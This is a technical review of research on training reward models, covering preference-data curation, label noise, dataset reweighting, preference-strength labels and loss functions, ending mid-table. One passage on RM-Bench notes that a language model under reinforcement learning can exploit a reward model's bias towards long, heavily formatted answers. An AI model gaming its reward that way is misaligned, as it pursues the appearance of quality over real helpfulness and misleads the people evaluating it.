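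A bad dataset can make a reward model perform much worse. The average scores run from 44.8, for a set of harmlessness comparisons, to 69.4, for a mixture that the Allen Institute for AI made for one of its OLMo 2 models. However, ten datasets near the top are within 1.1 points of one another. Combining all 39 datasets gives 68.9, slightly worse than the best one alone.

Reward models also scored higher when trained on a combination of sources that cover different things. Models trained on a single source average 55.5 with Magpie Ultra, 57.9 with OffsetBias, 63.0 with WildGuardMix and 63.6 with HelpSteer2. The Skywork set draws on all four, plus other Magpie data that reaches 67.0 at best on its own. The model trained on the Skywork set averages 69.1.

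### Size, label noise and contrast

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) looked for properties that predict how useful a preference dataset is. They compared four public datasets: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons; UltraFeedback, which has machine-written responses and labels; LMSYS, which has votes from a chatbot comparison site; and SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. They used base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and trained them all with the Bradley-Terry loss.

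Training on more preference pairs usually improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. SafeRLHF benefited most, with average gains of 2.4% to 4.7% each time the number of pairs doubled, and larger base models gained less than small ones. On RewardBench, extra pairs often made no difference and sometimes hurt. The choice of dataset mattered more than the number of pairs. UltraFeedback was best for Chat, HH-RLHF for Reasoning and SafeRLHF for Safety at every size tested. In one comparison, 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs scored higher than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on Safety, since HH-RLHF always led on Reasoning.

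The table gives the percentage of peak accuracy that each reward model retained when the chosen and rejected responses were swapped in a random 30% of pairs. This measures the models' sensitivity to label noise.

| Preference data | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 90.7 |
| LMSYS | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
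| UltraFeedback | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |

Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely robust to noise. That is fair given how many labels they corrupted, but the drops in accuracy are still large compared with the effects of most changes to the loss function. A model that would otherwise score 75% scores about 71% if it retains 95% of its accuracy, and 59% if it retains 79%.

A short calculation shows why random errors do so little damage. Suppose judges prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a fraction e of labels then flips at random. A then wins in the data with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.3, that is 0.66. A still wins more often than it loses, so the correct ranking survives, but the score gap that best fits the data shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66. The researchers also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as noise increased. Such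 noise should therefore do less harm in best-of-N, which depends only on the ranking, than in reinforcement learning, which also depends on the size of the score gaps.

With enough data, labeling errors average out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears.

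Real labelling errors are often systematic. If annotators consistently prefer the longer answer, a model trained on more of their labels will learn that preference more firmly. Random flipping can't reproduce this, so the robustness results don't justify skipping label checks.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether reward models learn more from pairs whose two responses are very different. They embedded each response and counted a pair as high-information if the cosine similarity between its two embeddings was below 0.8. With the number of pairs fixed, choosing high-information pairs often helped the 350M-parameter model but made little difference to models with 1 billion parameters or more.

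### Connectivity between training and test data

A dataset can be large and accurately labelled but contain few comparisons relevant to its eventual use. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) expresses this idea as a quantity called connectivity.

Imagine two reward models that agree about everything except computer code. If no training pair involves code, both fit the data equally well, and training has no basis for choosing between them. On a test full of code, however, they may give very different answers. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs rule out such ambiguities. For two scoring functions f and g, take

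(average squared difference between their score gaps on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g across test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts)

Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of functions the model could learn. In the code example, it is zero.

The researchers prove a lower limit on accuracy that depends on both connectivity and the size of the true score gaps. In simplified form, for any positive number k:

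accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

C depends on how flexible the model is and shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. Large true gaps help because the model's estimates of them can be somewhat wrong and still give the right order, and high connectivity helps by keeping those errors small.

An experiment on real data used 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets to train a linear scoring layer on frozen embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B. All the models were evaluated on the same UltraFeedback test set, which a Skywork-Reward-V2 model had relabelled. SHP consists of comparisons between Reddit responses.

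| Training data | Average learned score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2 |

With the loss, the base model and the number of pairs all fixed, accuracy varies by 8.2 points depending on the dataset. UltraFeedback has an advantage because the test comes from the same source, but accuracy still varies by 4.4 points across the other three. SHP gives higher accuracy than both safety-heavy datasets despite its smaller gaps, which fits the idea that coverage matters.

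Four datasets are too few to test a theory with two explanatory variables. HH-RLHF has larger gaps and higher connectivity than SafeRLHF but scores slightly lower, though the difference is small enough to be chance. In simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity is therefore more useful for spotting an unsuitable dataset than for choosing among reasonable ones.

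### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

The largest curation experiment is Skywork-Reward-V2, by Liu and colleagues (it also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*). People take part only in the first of its two curation stages.

The first stage starts with the decontaminated 80K set and a pool of unverified pairs. A language model writes a note for each pair that gives the task type, how objective and how controversial the preference is, which qualities the user seems to want, and a guideline for judging that prompt. Human annotators use these notes to check a portion of the pairs. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision. The developers test the reward model on these human-checked labels, which they call gold, and train it on labels from language models, which they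 call silver.

The stage then repeats a cycle eight times:

1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold ones.
2. Search the unverified pool for pairs that resemble the model's mistakes. If the model gives the correct response a probability p of 0.5 or less, retrieve up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise retrieve 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair at 0.6 brings in four and a pair at 0.95 brings in one.
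3. Ask several strong language models to label the retrieved pairs, showing them similar gold pairs as examples. Each model judges repeatedly, and the developers combine the verdicts.

This produced about a million pairs. The second stage extends the process to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The best reward model from the first stage checks each existing label, and the language models rejudge any pair whose label doesn't match that model's prediction. A separate "gold" reward model is trained only on human-verified pairs. One filter keeps a pair only if its label matches the gold model and either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without being relabelled.

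Consistency filtering could be circular, because a biased reward model will keep pairs whose labels reflect its bias. To check for this, the developers asked people to judge samples of the kept and flipped pairs. People agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to flip one, compared with 72% and 61% when the older Skywork 27B model did the filtering.

### Scale against curation

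The developers tracked how performance changed as the first stage accumulated pairs, using an early 16-million-pair version of the data. They trained models on the original labels, on filtered pairs, and on filtered pairs plus rejected pairs with their labels swapped. They also repeated the filtering and swapping without human guidance, using only the reward model and language models. The table shows average benchmark scores.

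| Training data | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered, with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered and corrected, with human guidance | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered, no human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered and corrected, no human guidance | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

Eight rounds of extra data with the original labels added 2.2 points. By the end, human-guided filtering scored 6.8 points higher than the original labels, and correcting the rejected pairs increased that gain to 10.8 points. This comparison is the strongest evidence that curation matters, because the candidate pairs come from the same pool in every row.

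Correcting errors by swapping preference labels added 4 points when people guided the process but only 0.3 when it was automatic, so it is worthwhile only if the method for finding the errors is good.

The pattern continued at larger scale, where adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the model beyond its starting point. An 8B model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, outperformed the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters.

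Among the finished models, the 1.7B version averages 75.2 on the seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the 70B INF-ORM. But it uses a newer base model, Qwen3, so the data can't explain the whole difference, and it still trails INF-ORM on both versions of RewardBench. Comparing models built on Llama 3.1 8B is fairer. The earlier Skywork model averages 69.1 and the new one 85.8, with the same loss. Some training settings also changed, including a much larger batch size, though the developers found that this sped up training without affecting the final scores.

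The base model still matters when the data are excellent. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Qwen3 8B averages 79.3, Gemma 2 9B 82.8 and Llama 3.1 8B 85.8.

The improvement also carried over to reinforcement learning. The developers trained a Llama 3.1 8B language model against the old and new 8B reward models and averaged its scores on four tests of conversation and instruction following. The average was 33.2 before reinforcement learning, 31.6 with the old reward model, and 40.9 with the new one.

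### Which part of the annotation helped

Rerunning the whole pipeline without each component was impractical, so Liu and colleagues tested the components in the first cycle only. Filtering the pairs with language models, without human-labelled examples, improved the score by 0.1. Human filtering improved it by 2.3 over the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs improved the score by 0.9 over using them without examples.

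A separate test compared three ways of organising the human work, starting from a model that scored 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The machine-written notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people worked on a different set of pairs each time so that they would not remember their answers. Before annotation, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation, and the 1.1-point gain is not far outside that range. Only the full protocol has a clear effect. Human labels seem valuable mainly when annotators can check facts and code, which may be why adding ordinary crowd judgements has not produced similar gains.

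### Reweighting the same pairs

Two studies from autumn 2026 keep the same preference pairs and change only how much weight each pair gets. Driss and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 155,577 human preferences from the chatbot comparison site Arena. On held-out science, maths and coding pairs, its Bradley-Terry loss was 0.663, only slightly better than the 0.693 it would get by assigning each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Using the learned weights described in the first section reduced the loss to 0.557.

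That comparison favours the learned weights, because learning them used 6,796 pairs from the target subject that were not used to train the plain model. In a second comparison, both approaches had the same number of target pairs. For every number of pairs tested, using 250 to learn weights and training directly on the rest worked better than training directly on all of them.

The study's results on machine labels agree with those of Liu and colleagues. A model trained on 45,000 human-labelled pairs did better than one trained on those pairs plus 110,000 labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The combined data did best once the weights could reduce the influence of the bad machine labels. Weights learned with a 0.5B model also improved models of up to 7B, so they seem to reflect properties of the pairs and not just of one model.

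Driss and colleagues also compared changing the loss with changing the weights. They wanted the reward model's average scores to rank a set of language models in the same order as human voters did. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they match exactly.

| Training loss | Goal used to choose the weights | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None, all pairs equal | 0.541 |
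| Bradley-Terry | Low Bradley-Terry loss on target pairs | 0.565 |
| Ranking loss | None, all pairs equal | 0.325 |
| Bradley-Terry | Accurate ranking of language models | 0.625 |

Training directly for the desired ranking made the ranking much worse. Keeping the ordinary loss and using the ranking goal to choose the weights improved it, and the advantage held on nine sets of language models that the researchers had kept out of training. The comparison covers only one unusual goal and one alternative loss, but it is a rare case where the same researchers varied both the preference data and the training objective, starting from the same dataset.

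Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, found a limit to what weighting preference pairs can do. They tried to reduce reward models' bias towards long, heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench measures this bias by pairing correct and incorrect answers in different styles. On its Easy split the correct answer is the longer or more formatted one, and on its Hard split the incorrect answer is. The researchers estimated how each pair in the decontaminated Skywork set affected the loss on each split, then chose weights to trade performance on Easy for better performance on Hard. They gave about 5% of the pairs negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the labels.

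| Gemma 2 9B, mean of five runs | Equal weights | New weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | −14.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | −1.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | +14.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | −0.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | −1.4 |

The weights changed which mistakes the model made but not how many. That change may be useful in reinforcement learning, where a language model can exploit the reward model's preference for length, but an average score would not show it. A more detailed set of targets raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. Because the researchers used RM-Bench to compute the weights, the RM-Bench gains don't show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar test.

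Across their repeated runs, which differed only in random seed, RewardBench 2 scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If RewardBench is similarly noisy, the 0.7-point gain from the Skywork filter on Llama could easily be due to chance.

### Evidence from training language models

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the labels, prompts and response pairs one at a time. Its evidence about reward models is indirect, because it trained none. It instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, and tested that language model. With 14,000 pairs and fixed training settings, the average score rose from 40.4 to 45.7 as improvements to the data accumulated.

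| Change to the data | Gain |
|---|---|
| The labelling model rates each response separately instead of comparing two | 1.78 |
| The two ratings differ by a moderate amount | 0.45 |
| The chosen response has a high rating | 1.36 |
| Each pair has one response from the model in training and one from another model | 0.65 |
| Different models' responses to the prompt get similar ratings | 1.07 |

The benefit of highly rated responses supports the Skywork developers' decision to rank pairs by the average quality of both answers. The finding about mixing in the model's own responses may not apply to reward models, because it concerns the language model that DPO trains. The gain from each change also depends on the order in which He and colleagues made the changes.

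Preference labels from Llama 3.1 70B, prompted to rate responses, produced better language models than labels from the Skywork 27B reward model, by 1.4 points on average. Yet Llama scored only 84.0 on RewardBench, while Skywork scored 94.3. A high RewardBench score is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model to label preference data.

Code offers a cleaner way to vary label quality, because tests can determine which program is right. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on programs for two sets of problems, one with verified tests and one with machine-written tests. They then used each reward model to train the same language model on a third set of problems. The reward model trained with verified tests led to better results on all three benchmarks, by 0.7 points on LiveCodeBench, 2.6 on CodeContests and 4.4 on CodeForces. The two sets also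 contained different problems, so some of the gain may come from better problems.

Zhu and colleagues' standard method labels a program correct only if it passes every test. They also tried a lenient label that accepted any program passing more than 70% of the tests. After reinforcement learning, the average score was 38.6 with strict labels and 37.9 with lenient ones. The lenient labels gave better results on CodeContests and CodeForces, but a 4.8-point drop on MBPP, a set of simpler problems, accounted for their lower average. Partial credit contains information that a pass-or-fail label omits, and here it helped on the harder problems even though some faulty programs counted as correct.

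## Do attribute and strength labels help, and does the gain come from the labels or from the loss?

Extra labels can raise a reward model's benchmark score by about one to three points if the training objective uses them well. The best-supported gains come from labels that show how strongly, or how unanimously, people prefer one response to another. Rating separate qualities such as coherence and verbosity has added little to a single rating of overall helpfulness.

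It is hard to tell whether the gain comes from the labels or the loss, because regression and Bradley-Terry models are trained on different labels. The standard Bradley-Terry loss also does not account for preference strength, so using strength labels requires modifying the loss.

### Two kinds of label for the same responses

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2-Preference to allow a matched-data comparison. It covers the same responses as their earlier HelpSteer2 dataset, which has two responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. In one sitting, the same people rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then compared the two responses. The ratings and preferences are therefore closely related, with a correlation of 0.90 between the stated preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings.

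The cleaning rules keep only pairs on which all the retained annotators prefer the same response. Suppose four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The three closest annotations, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, more than the permitted two, so the researchers drop the pair. They also drop a pair annotated −1, −1 and 1, because the average rounds to zero even though the annotations are close enough.

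Keeping the three closest annotations and dropping the pairs with the widest disagreements produced most of the rise in agreement, bringing Cohen's kappa to 0.843. Its final value was 0.878. Retraining is a better test of whether this cleaning helped. When Wang and colleagues put the widely disputed pairs back, the RewardBench score of one of their best models fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the annotations instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. Together, the two cleaning steps raised the score by 1.4 points, as much as most of the changes of loss in the same study.

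The Bradley-Terry and regression models were not trained on exactly the same data. The Bradley-Terry models made one pass through the 6,766 training pairs left after filtering, because a longer run overfitted. The regression models made two passes through the HelpSteer2 ratings, apparently including ratings of responses whose comparisons the researchers had dropped. The reported computing times, 24 node-hours for regression and 8 for Bradley-Terry, are consistent with two passes over 1.5 times as much data. Any benefit from the extra responses would go to the regression models.

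### Five objectives on one base model

All the models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In the formulas below, d is the score gap and m is the preference strength (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better").

| Objective | Loss | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-attribute regression | Mean of (predicted − human rating)² over five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
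| Helpfulness-only regression | (predicted − human helpfulness rating)² | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d) | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d − m) | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | −m log σ(d) | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

(Models trained to write out the annotators' reasons scored lower than all five.)

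Wang and colleagues conclude that it is important for the objective to account fully for the information in the labels, and that the data format and training approach do not matter much. In their conference slides, they say that regression and Bradley-Terry perform similarly but can complement each other.

The best scores for each type of model support this, at 93.0 for regression and 92.7 for Bradley-Terry. But two other results do not fit. Margin Bradley-Terry uses the same strength labels as the scaled version, yet scores no higher than regular Bradley-Terry, which ignores them. And five-attribute regression uses more of the annotators' information than helpfulness-only regression but scores 0.6 points lower. Capturing all the information is evidently not enough, because the loss also has to use it in a way that helps.

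The five-attribute model lost despite an unusual advantage. The researchers used RewardBench itself to choose the best weights for combining the model's five outputs into one score. They searched weights between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations.

Every model in the table benefited from some selection on RewardBench, the test used to score it. The researchers tried three learning rates for each objective, evaluated up to four checkpoints per run, and reported the checkpoint with the highest score. They did not report repeated runs. The 0.3-point difference between the best regression and Bradley-Terry models is therefore very weak evidence that either objective is better. The 1.2-point advantage of scaled over regular Bradley-Terry is more substantial, but it also rests on a single comparison. The gain comes from Chat Hard and Safety, while Reasoning falls by 1.9 points.

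### What a "much better" label does to the loss

The margin and scaled losses both respond to preference strength, but at different points in training. The table shows a pair that annotators labelled "much better", so m is 3. As before, the push is the slope of the loss.

| Score gap | Regular loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Regular push | Margin push | Scaled push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
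| −3 | 3.049 | 6.002 | 9.146 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 2.858 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 4.018 | 3.940 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 2.193 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.142 |

In the pair with a gap of 1, the model has the order right but gives the chosen response only a modest lead. The margin loss subtracts 3 from the gap, so the loss is 2.127, as if the model had the order wrong by 2. The scaled loss triples the regular loss, from 0.313 to 0.940. Wang and colleagues worry that such a high margin loss on a correctly ordered pair could lead the model away from predictions it already gets right.

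The pushes suggest a more specific problem with the margin loss. Under this loss, the strength label makes almost no difference to the pairs that most need correcting, those the model has in the wrong order, because the push can never exceed 1. At a gap of −1, the margin loss pushes with a force of 0.982 if the label is "much better" and 0.881 if it is "slightly better". The scaled loss pushes with 2.193 and 0.731, a ratio of three to one. At a gap of 1, the two losses push almost equally hard. At a gap of 3, the margin loss still pushes at 0.5, while the scaled loss has almost stopped.

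Scaled Bradley-Terry is therefore a weighting method like that of Driss and colleagues, except that its weights come from annotators instead of being learned. On that view, the 1.2-point gain comes mainly from the labels.

The gain may come from reducing the influence of wrong labels rather than from preference strength itself. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators probably make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, and the slight ones get less weight. Shuffling the strength labels among the pairs would show how much of the gain depends on those labels, but the study does not include this test.

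### Learning how much each strength label should count

The values 3, 2 and 1 are somewhat arbitrary. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that they aren't based on a model of human judgement, and that developers have to choose new values whenever the labelling scale changes. It makes the same objection to a third approach, soft labels, which turns each strength into a probability that the chosen response is better. For example, "significantly better" might become 95% and "negligibly better" 65%. The loss is then lowest at a reward gap of 2.94 for "significantly better" and 0.62 for "negligibly better".

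Afsharrad and colleagues instead use ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. It divides the possible score gaps into bands, one for each label, and learns the boundaries between bands along with the reward model. In one version, the probability of a label is:

P(label) = σ(upper boundary − d) − σ(lower boundary − d)

Suppose the band for "slightly better" runs from 0.5 to 1.5. If a pair with that label has a gap of 1, the label's probability is 0.245 and the loss is 1.41. If the gap were 4, the probability would drop to 0.047 and the loss would rise to 3.07. Training on this loss would therefore reduce the gap, whereas the regular, margin and scaled Bradley-Terry losses would widen it further.

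This is a cleaner test of the loss, because the competing methods also use strength labels. The researchers describe their results as "competitive or superior" across chat, reasoning and safety tests, which suggests that the new losses did not outperform the others on every test. Their models also predicted the strength label to within one level about 85% of the time. That is a lenient standard, but a model trained only on which response is better can't make such predictions. The benefit may therefore be greater for uses that depend on the size of score gaps, such as reinforcement learning, than for best-of-N.

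### Agreement is a better guide than stated strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) included a test with meaningless strength information. Its method ranks a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, without assigning a number to each level of strength, and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences.

For a group of two comparisons, with gap d₁ for the stronger preference and d₂ for the weaker one, the loss is:

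loss = −log [e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1)] − log [e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)]

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always ranks last. This pushes the real gaps above zero, so that the chosen responses score higher than the rejected ones. If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 1, the loss is 0.72. If d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 2, the loss rises to 1.53, although the chosen response still scores higher in both comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss totals 0.44 in either case. With only one comparison in a group, the ResponseRank loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

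Because ResponseRank uses only the order within a group, it can use signals that are not comparable across the whole dataset, such as response time. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, but some people are faster than others, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare times only within one annotator's work. In simulations with annotators of varying speed, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% as much data.

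They then tried several strength signals on MultiPref, a dataset of real preferences from 227 crowdworkers, with four annotations for each comparison. The results are averages over 30 runs with different training and test splits.

| Strength signal | Result on RewardBench 2 compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | +3.0 points |
| Annotator's stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | +0.6 points, not statistically significant (p = 0.414) |
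| Response time | Poor performance |
| Random order | No lasting benefit |

The random version best separates the effects of label and loss because it uses the new loss with rankings that contain no information about strength. On held-out MultiPref pairs, it did better than Bradley-Terry trained for the same three epochs, so the loss alone seems to reduce overfitting. That improvement did not carry over to RewardBench 2. Improving there required an informative signal, so the 3.0-point gain comes largely from the labels. With agreement as the signal, ResponseRank also matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs.

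Response time may have failed because it reflected much more than the difficulty of choosing. Annotators also had to state the strength of their preference, judge individual qualities and write a justification. A simpler task might produce a better signal.

The weak result for stated strength seems to conflict with the 1.2-point gain from scaled Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2-Preference. One likely reason is that MultiPref's strength labels are noisier. Each comes from one person choosing between two levels, while HelpSteer2-Preference averages three people's judgements. There, a pair gets a strength of 3 only if at least two people choose "much better" and the other chooses at least "better". Kaufmann and colleagues add that their method can rank two comparisons only if the strength labels differ, which left less usable data. The difference could also be chance, since the HelpSteer2-Preference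 result comes from single runs.

Measuring agreement requires several annotations for every pair, which the comparison does not account for. When four annotators split evenly, the preference may be weak, but the final label is also more likely to be wrong. The main experiment does not test Bradley-Terry with disputed pairs simply removed or given less weight, so some of the gain may be available without the ranking loss. This is plausible because Wang and colleagues did benefit from removing disputed pairs.

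### Ratings first, preferences second

Wang and colleagues got their best results by training first on ratings and then on preferences. They started with the helpfulness-only regression model, which scored 93.0, and trained it further on preference pairs. The regular Bradley-Terry loss lowered the score to 92.7, the margin version left it at 93.0, and the scaled version raised it to 93.7.

The researchers then raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1 with ExPO, or weight extrapolation, which takes the change in weights between the regression model and the final one and extends it in the same direction. They searched 28 values for the extension factor and chose 1.52. ExPO uses no new labels and no new loss, so the 0.4-point gain is not evidence for either. Removing 42 prompts that overlapped slightly with RewardBench also changed the 93.7 model's score by 0.4 points.

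Other experiments changed one part of the recipe at a time.

| Recipe | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings, then preferences with scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, but with pairs made from the ratings | 92.9 |
| The same, but with regular Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Preferences with scaled Bradley-Terry only | 92.7 |
| Ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences first, then ratings | 92.2 |

The second row is the best evidence that the two kinds of label complement each other. The researchers kept the starting model and the loss but replaced the collected preferences with pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings. The score fell by 0.8 points, to slightly below that of the regression model alone. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause, because the helpfulness ratings differed for about 73% of the prompts, enough to produce roughly as many pairs as the filtered preferences. The model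 had already learned what it could from the ratings and improved only when it was trained on new judgements.

But the labels can't explain everything. In the last row, the ratings, preferences and two losses are the same, yet reversing the order of training lowers the score by 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the scores. Their best Bradley-Terry model gives scores between roughly −35 and 5, while helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4, so a regression that starts from such a model begins with very large errors. In the successful order, regression comes first and gives Bradley-Terry training a sensible starting point. The combined recipe works because the ratings and preferences contain different information and because the first stage prepares the model for the second.

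Collected preferences also did better in a test with language models. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train the same model on either the collected preferences or the pairs made from ratings, then compared the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers.

| Training data and objective | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.1 | 55.7 |
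| Pairs made from ratings, regular DPO | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| Collected preferences, regular DPO | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Collected preferences, scaled DPO | 41.0 | 52.9 |

Collecting preferences directly adds 7.8 and 5.1 points over converting ratings into preferences. Also using preference strength adds only 0.6 and 0.1 points, well within the margin of error. None of these versions beats the original model on Arena Hard, so the results are better evidence about the relative quality of the labels than about the value of DPO on this dataset.

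### Do ratings of more attributes help?

Multi-attribute reward models were among the strongest open models in 2024. ArmoRM, the best known, learned 19 attributes from a mixture of public datasets, where each response had ratings for only some attributes. A second network, trained with Bradley-Terry on about a million examples, set each attribute's weight for a given prompt. ArmoRM combined attribute labels, preference labels, regression and Bradley-Terry, so its success does not show which of them mattered.

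Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a shared language model with two scoring layers, one for preferences and one for attributes, by minimising the sum of the two layers' losses. With Gemma 2B, 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the preference layer scored 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for Bradley-Terry alone. The attribute layer scored 65.4, compared with 55.8 for regression alone.

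The 6.8-point gain for the preference layer is probably overstated. As with APLOT, the Bradley-Terry score comes from an earlier paper and is well below the 68.2 that Xie and colleagues got in a similar set-up. The joint model was also trained on about 20,000 additional responses, so the gain could come from the extra data rather than the attribute ratings.

Zhang and colleagues avoided that second problem in another experiment by training on the Skywork pairs and using HelpSteer2 ratings only for examples already in the Skywork set, which added labels but no new responses. They used the reward model for best-of-N and reinforcement learning on prompts from a different dataset, with a larger reward model as the judge. The jointly trained model did better than Bradley-Terry alone in both, even when they scored responses with only its preference layer. Training the two models separately and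 averaging their scores did worse than Bradley-Terry alone in best-of-N, so the benefit depends on joint training. The added regression loss might have helped even with uninformative ratings, and ruling that out would require a version with shuffled ratings.

The advantage is less clear on ordinary benchmarks. An 8B version of Zhang and colleagues' joint model, trained on the Skywork pairs and HelpSteer2, matched ArmoRM's 90.4 on RewardBench with 20,000 rated responses, compared with ArmoRM's 585,400. But the Skywork developers reached 92.5 by training the same base model on the same pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and no attribute ratings. The joint model's 90.4 comes from its attribute layer, so it shows that preference data can make up for a shortage of ratings, but it doesn't show that ratings improve on preferences.

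Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared attributes with preferences on a larger scale in *Diffusion Reward Models*. They trained a small diffusion model on top of a fixed language model to gradually turn random noise into a score. One version learned from ArmoRM's attribute data, and the other learned from preference pairs, with a Bradley-Terry term in its loss.

| Labels | Training examples | Responses | Average of six benchmark scores |
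|---|---|---|---|
| 19 attributes | 569,000 rated responses | 569,000 | 66.2 |
| 19 attributes, half the data | 284,000 rated responses | 284,000 | 65.1 |
| Preferences | 273,000 pairs | 546,000 | 65.8 |

The researchers treat the second and third rows as the fairer comparison because they have similar numbers of training examples. In that comparison, preferences lead by 0.7 points. But each preference pair contains two responses, so the full attribute set is closer to the preference set in number of responses, and with the full set, attributes lead by 0.4 points. When the researchers scored the benchmarks ten times with different random noise, that lead shrank to less than 0.2. The two datasets also contain different prompts and responses. At most, the comparison shows that neither kind of label has a large advantage.

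*Diffusion Reward Models* reports that a model trained on 19 attributes scored 63.9 on RewardBench 2, while one trained on five attributes and a similar number of responses scored 54.6. The researchers credit the wider range of attributes. However, the five-attribute data came from UltraFeedback alone and the 19-attribute data from many sources, and combining sources can improve a reward model even without attribute labels.

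*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tests the simpler addition of "good", "normal" and "bad" labels. A variant of its ordinal reward model learns to put most of the probability in the part of its 1 to 9 scale that matches the label. The table shows how the scores changed for four sizes of Qwen 2.5.

| Model size | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
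|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −1.6 | +1.2 | +1.1 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| 14B | −2.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
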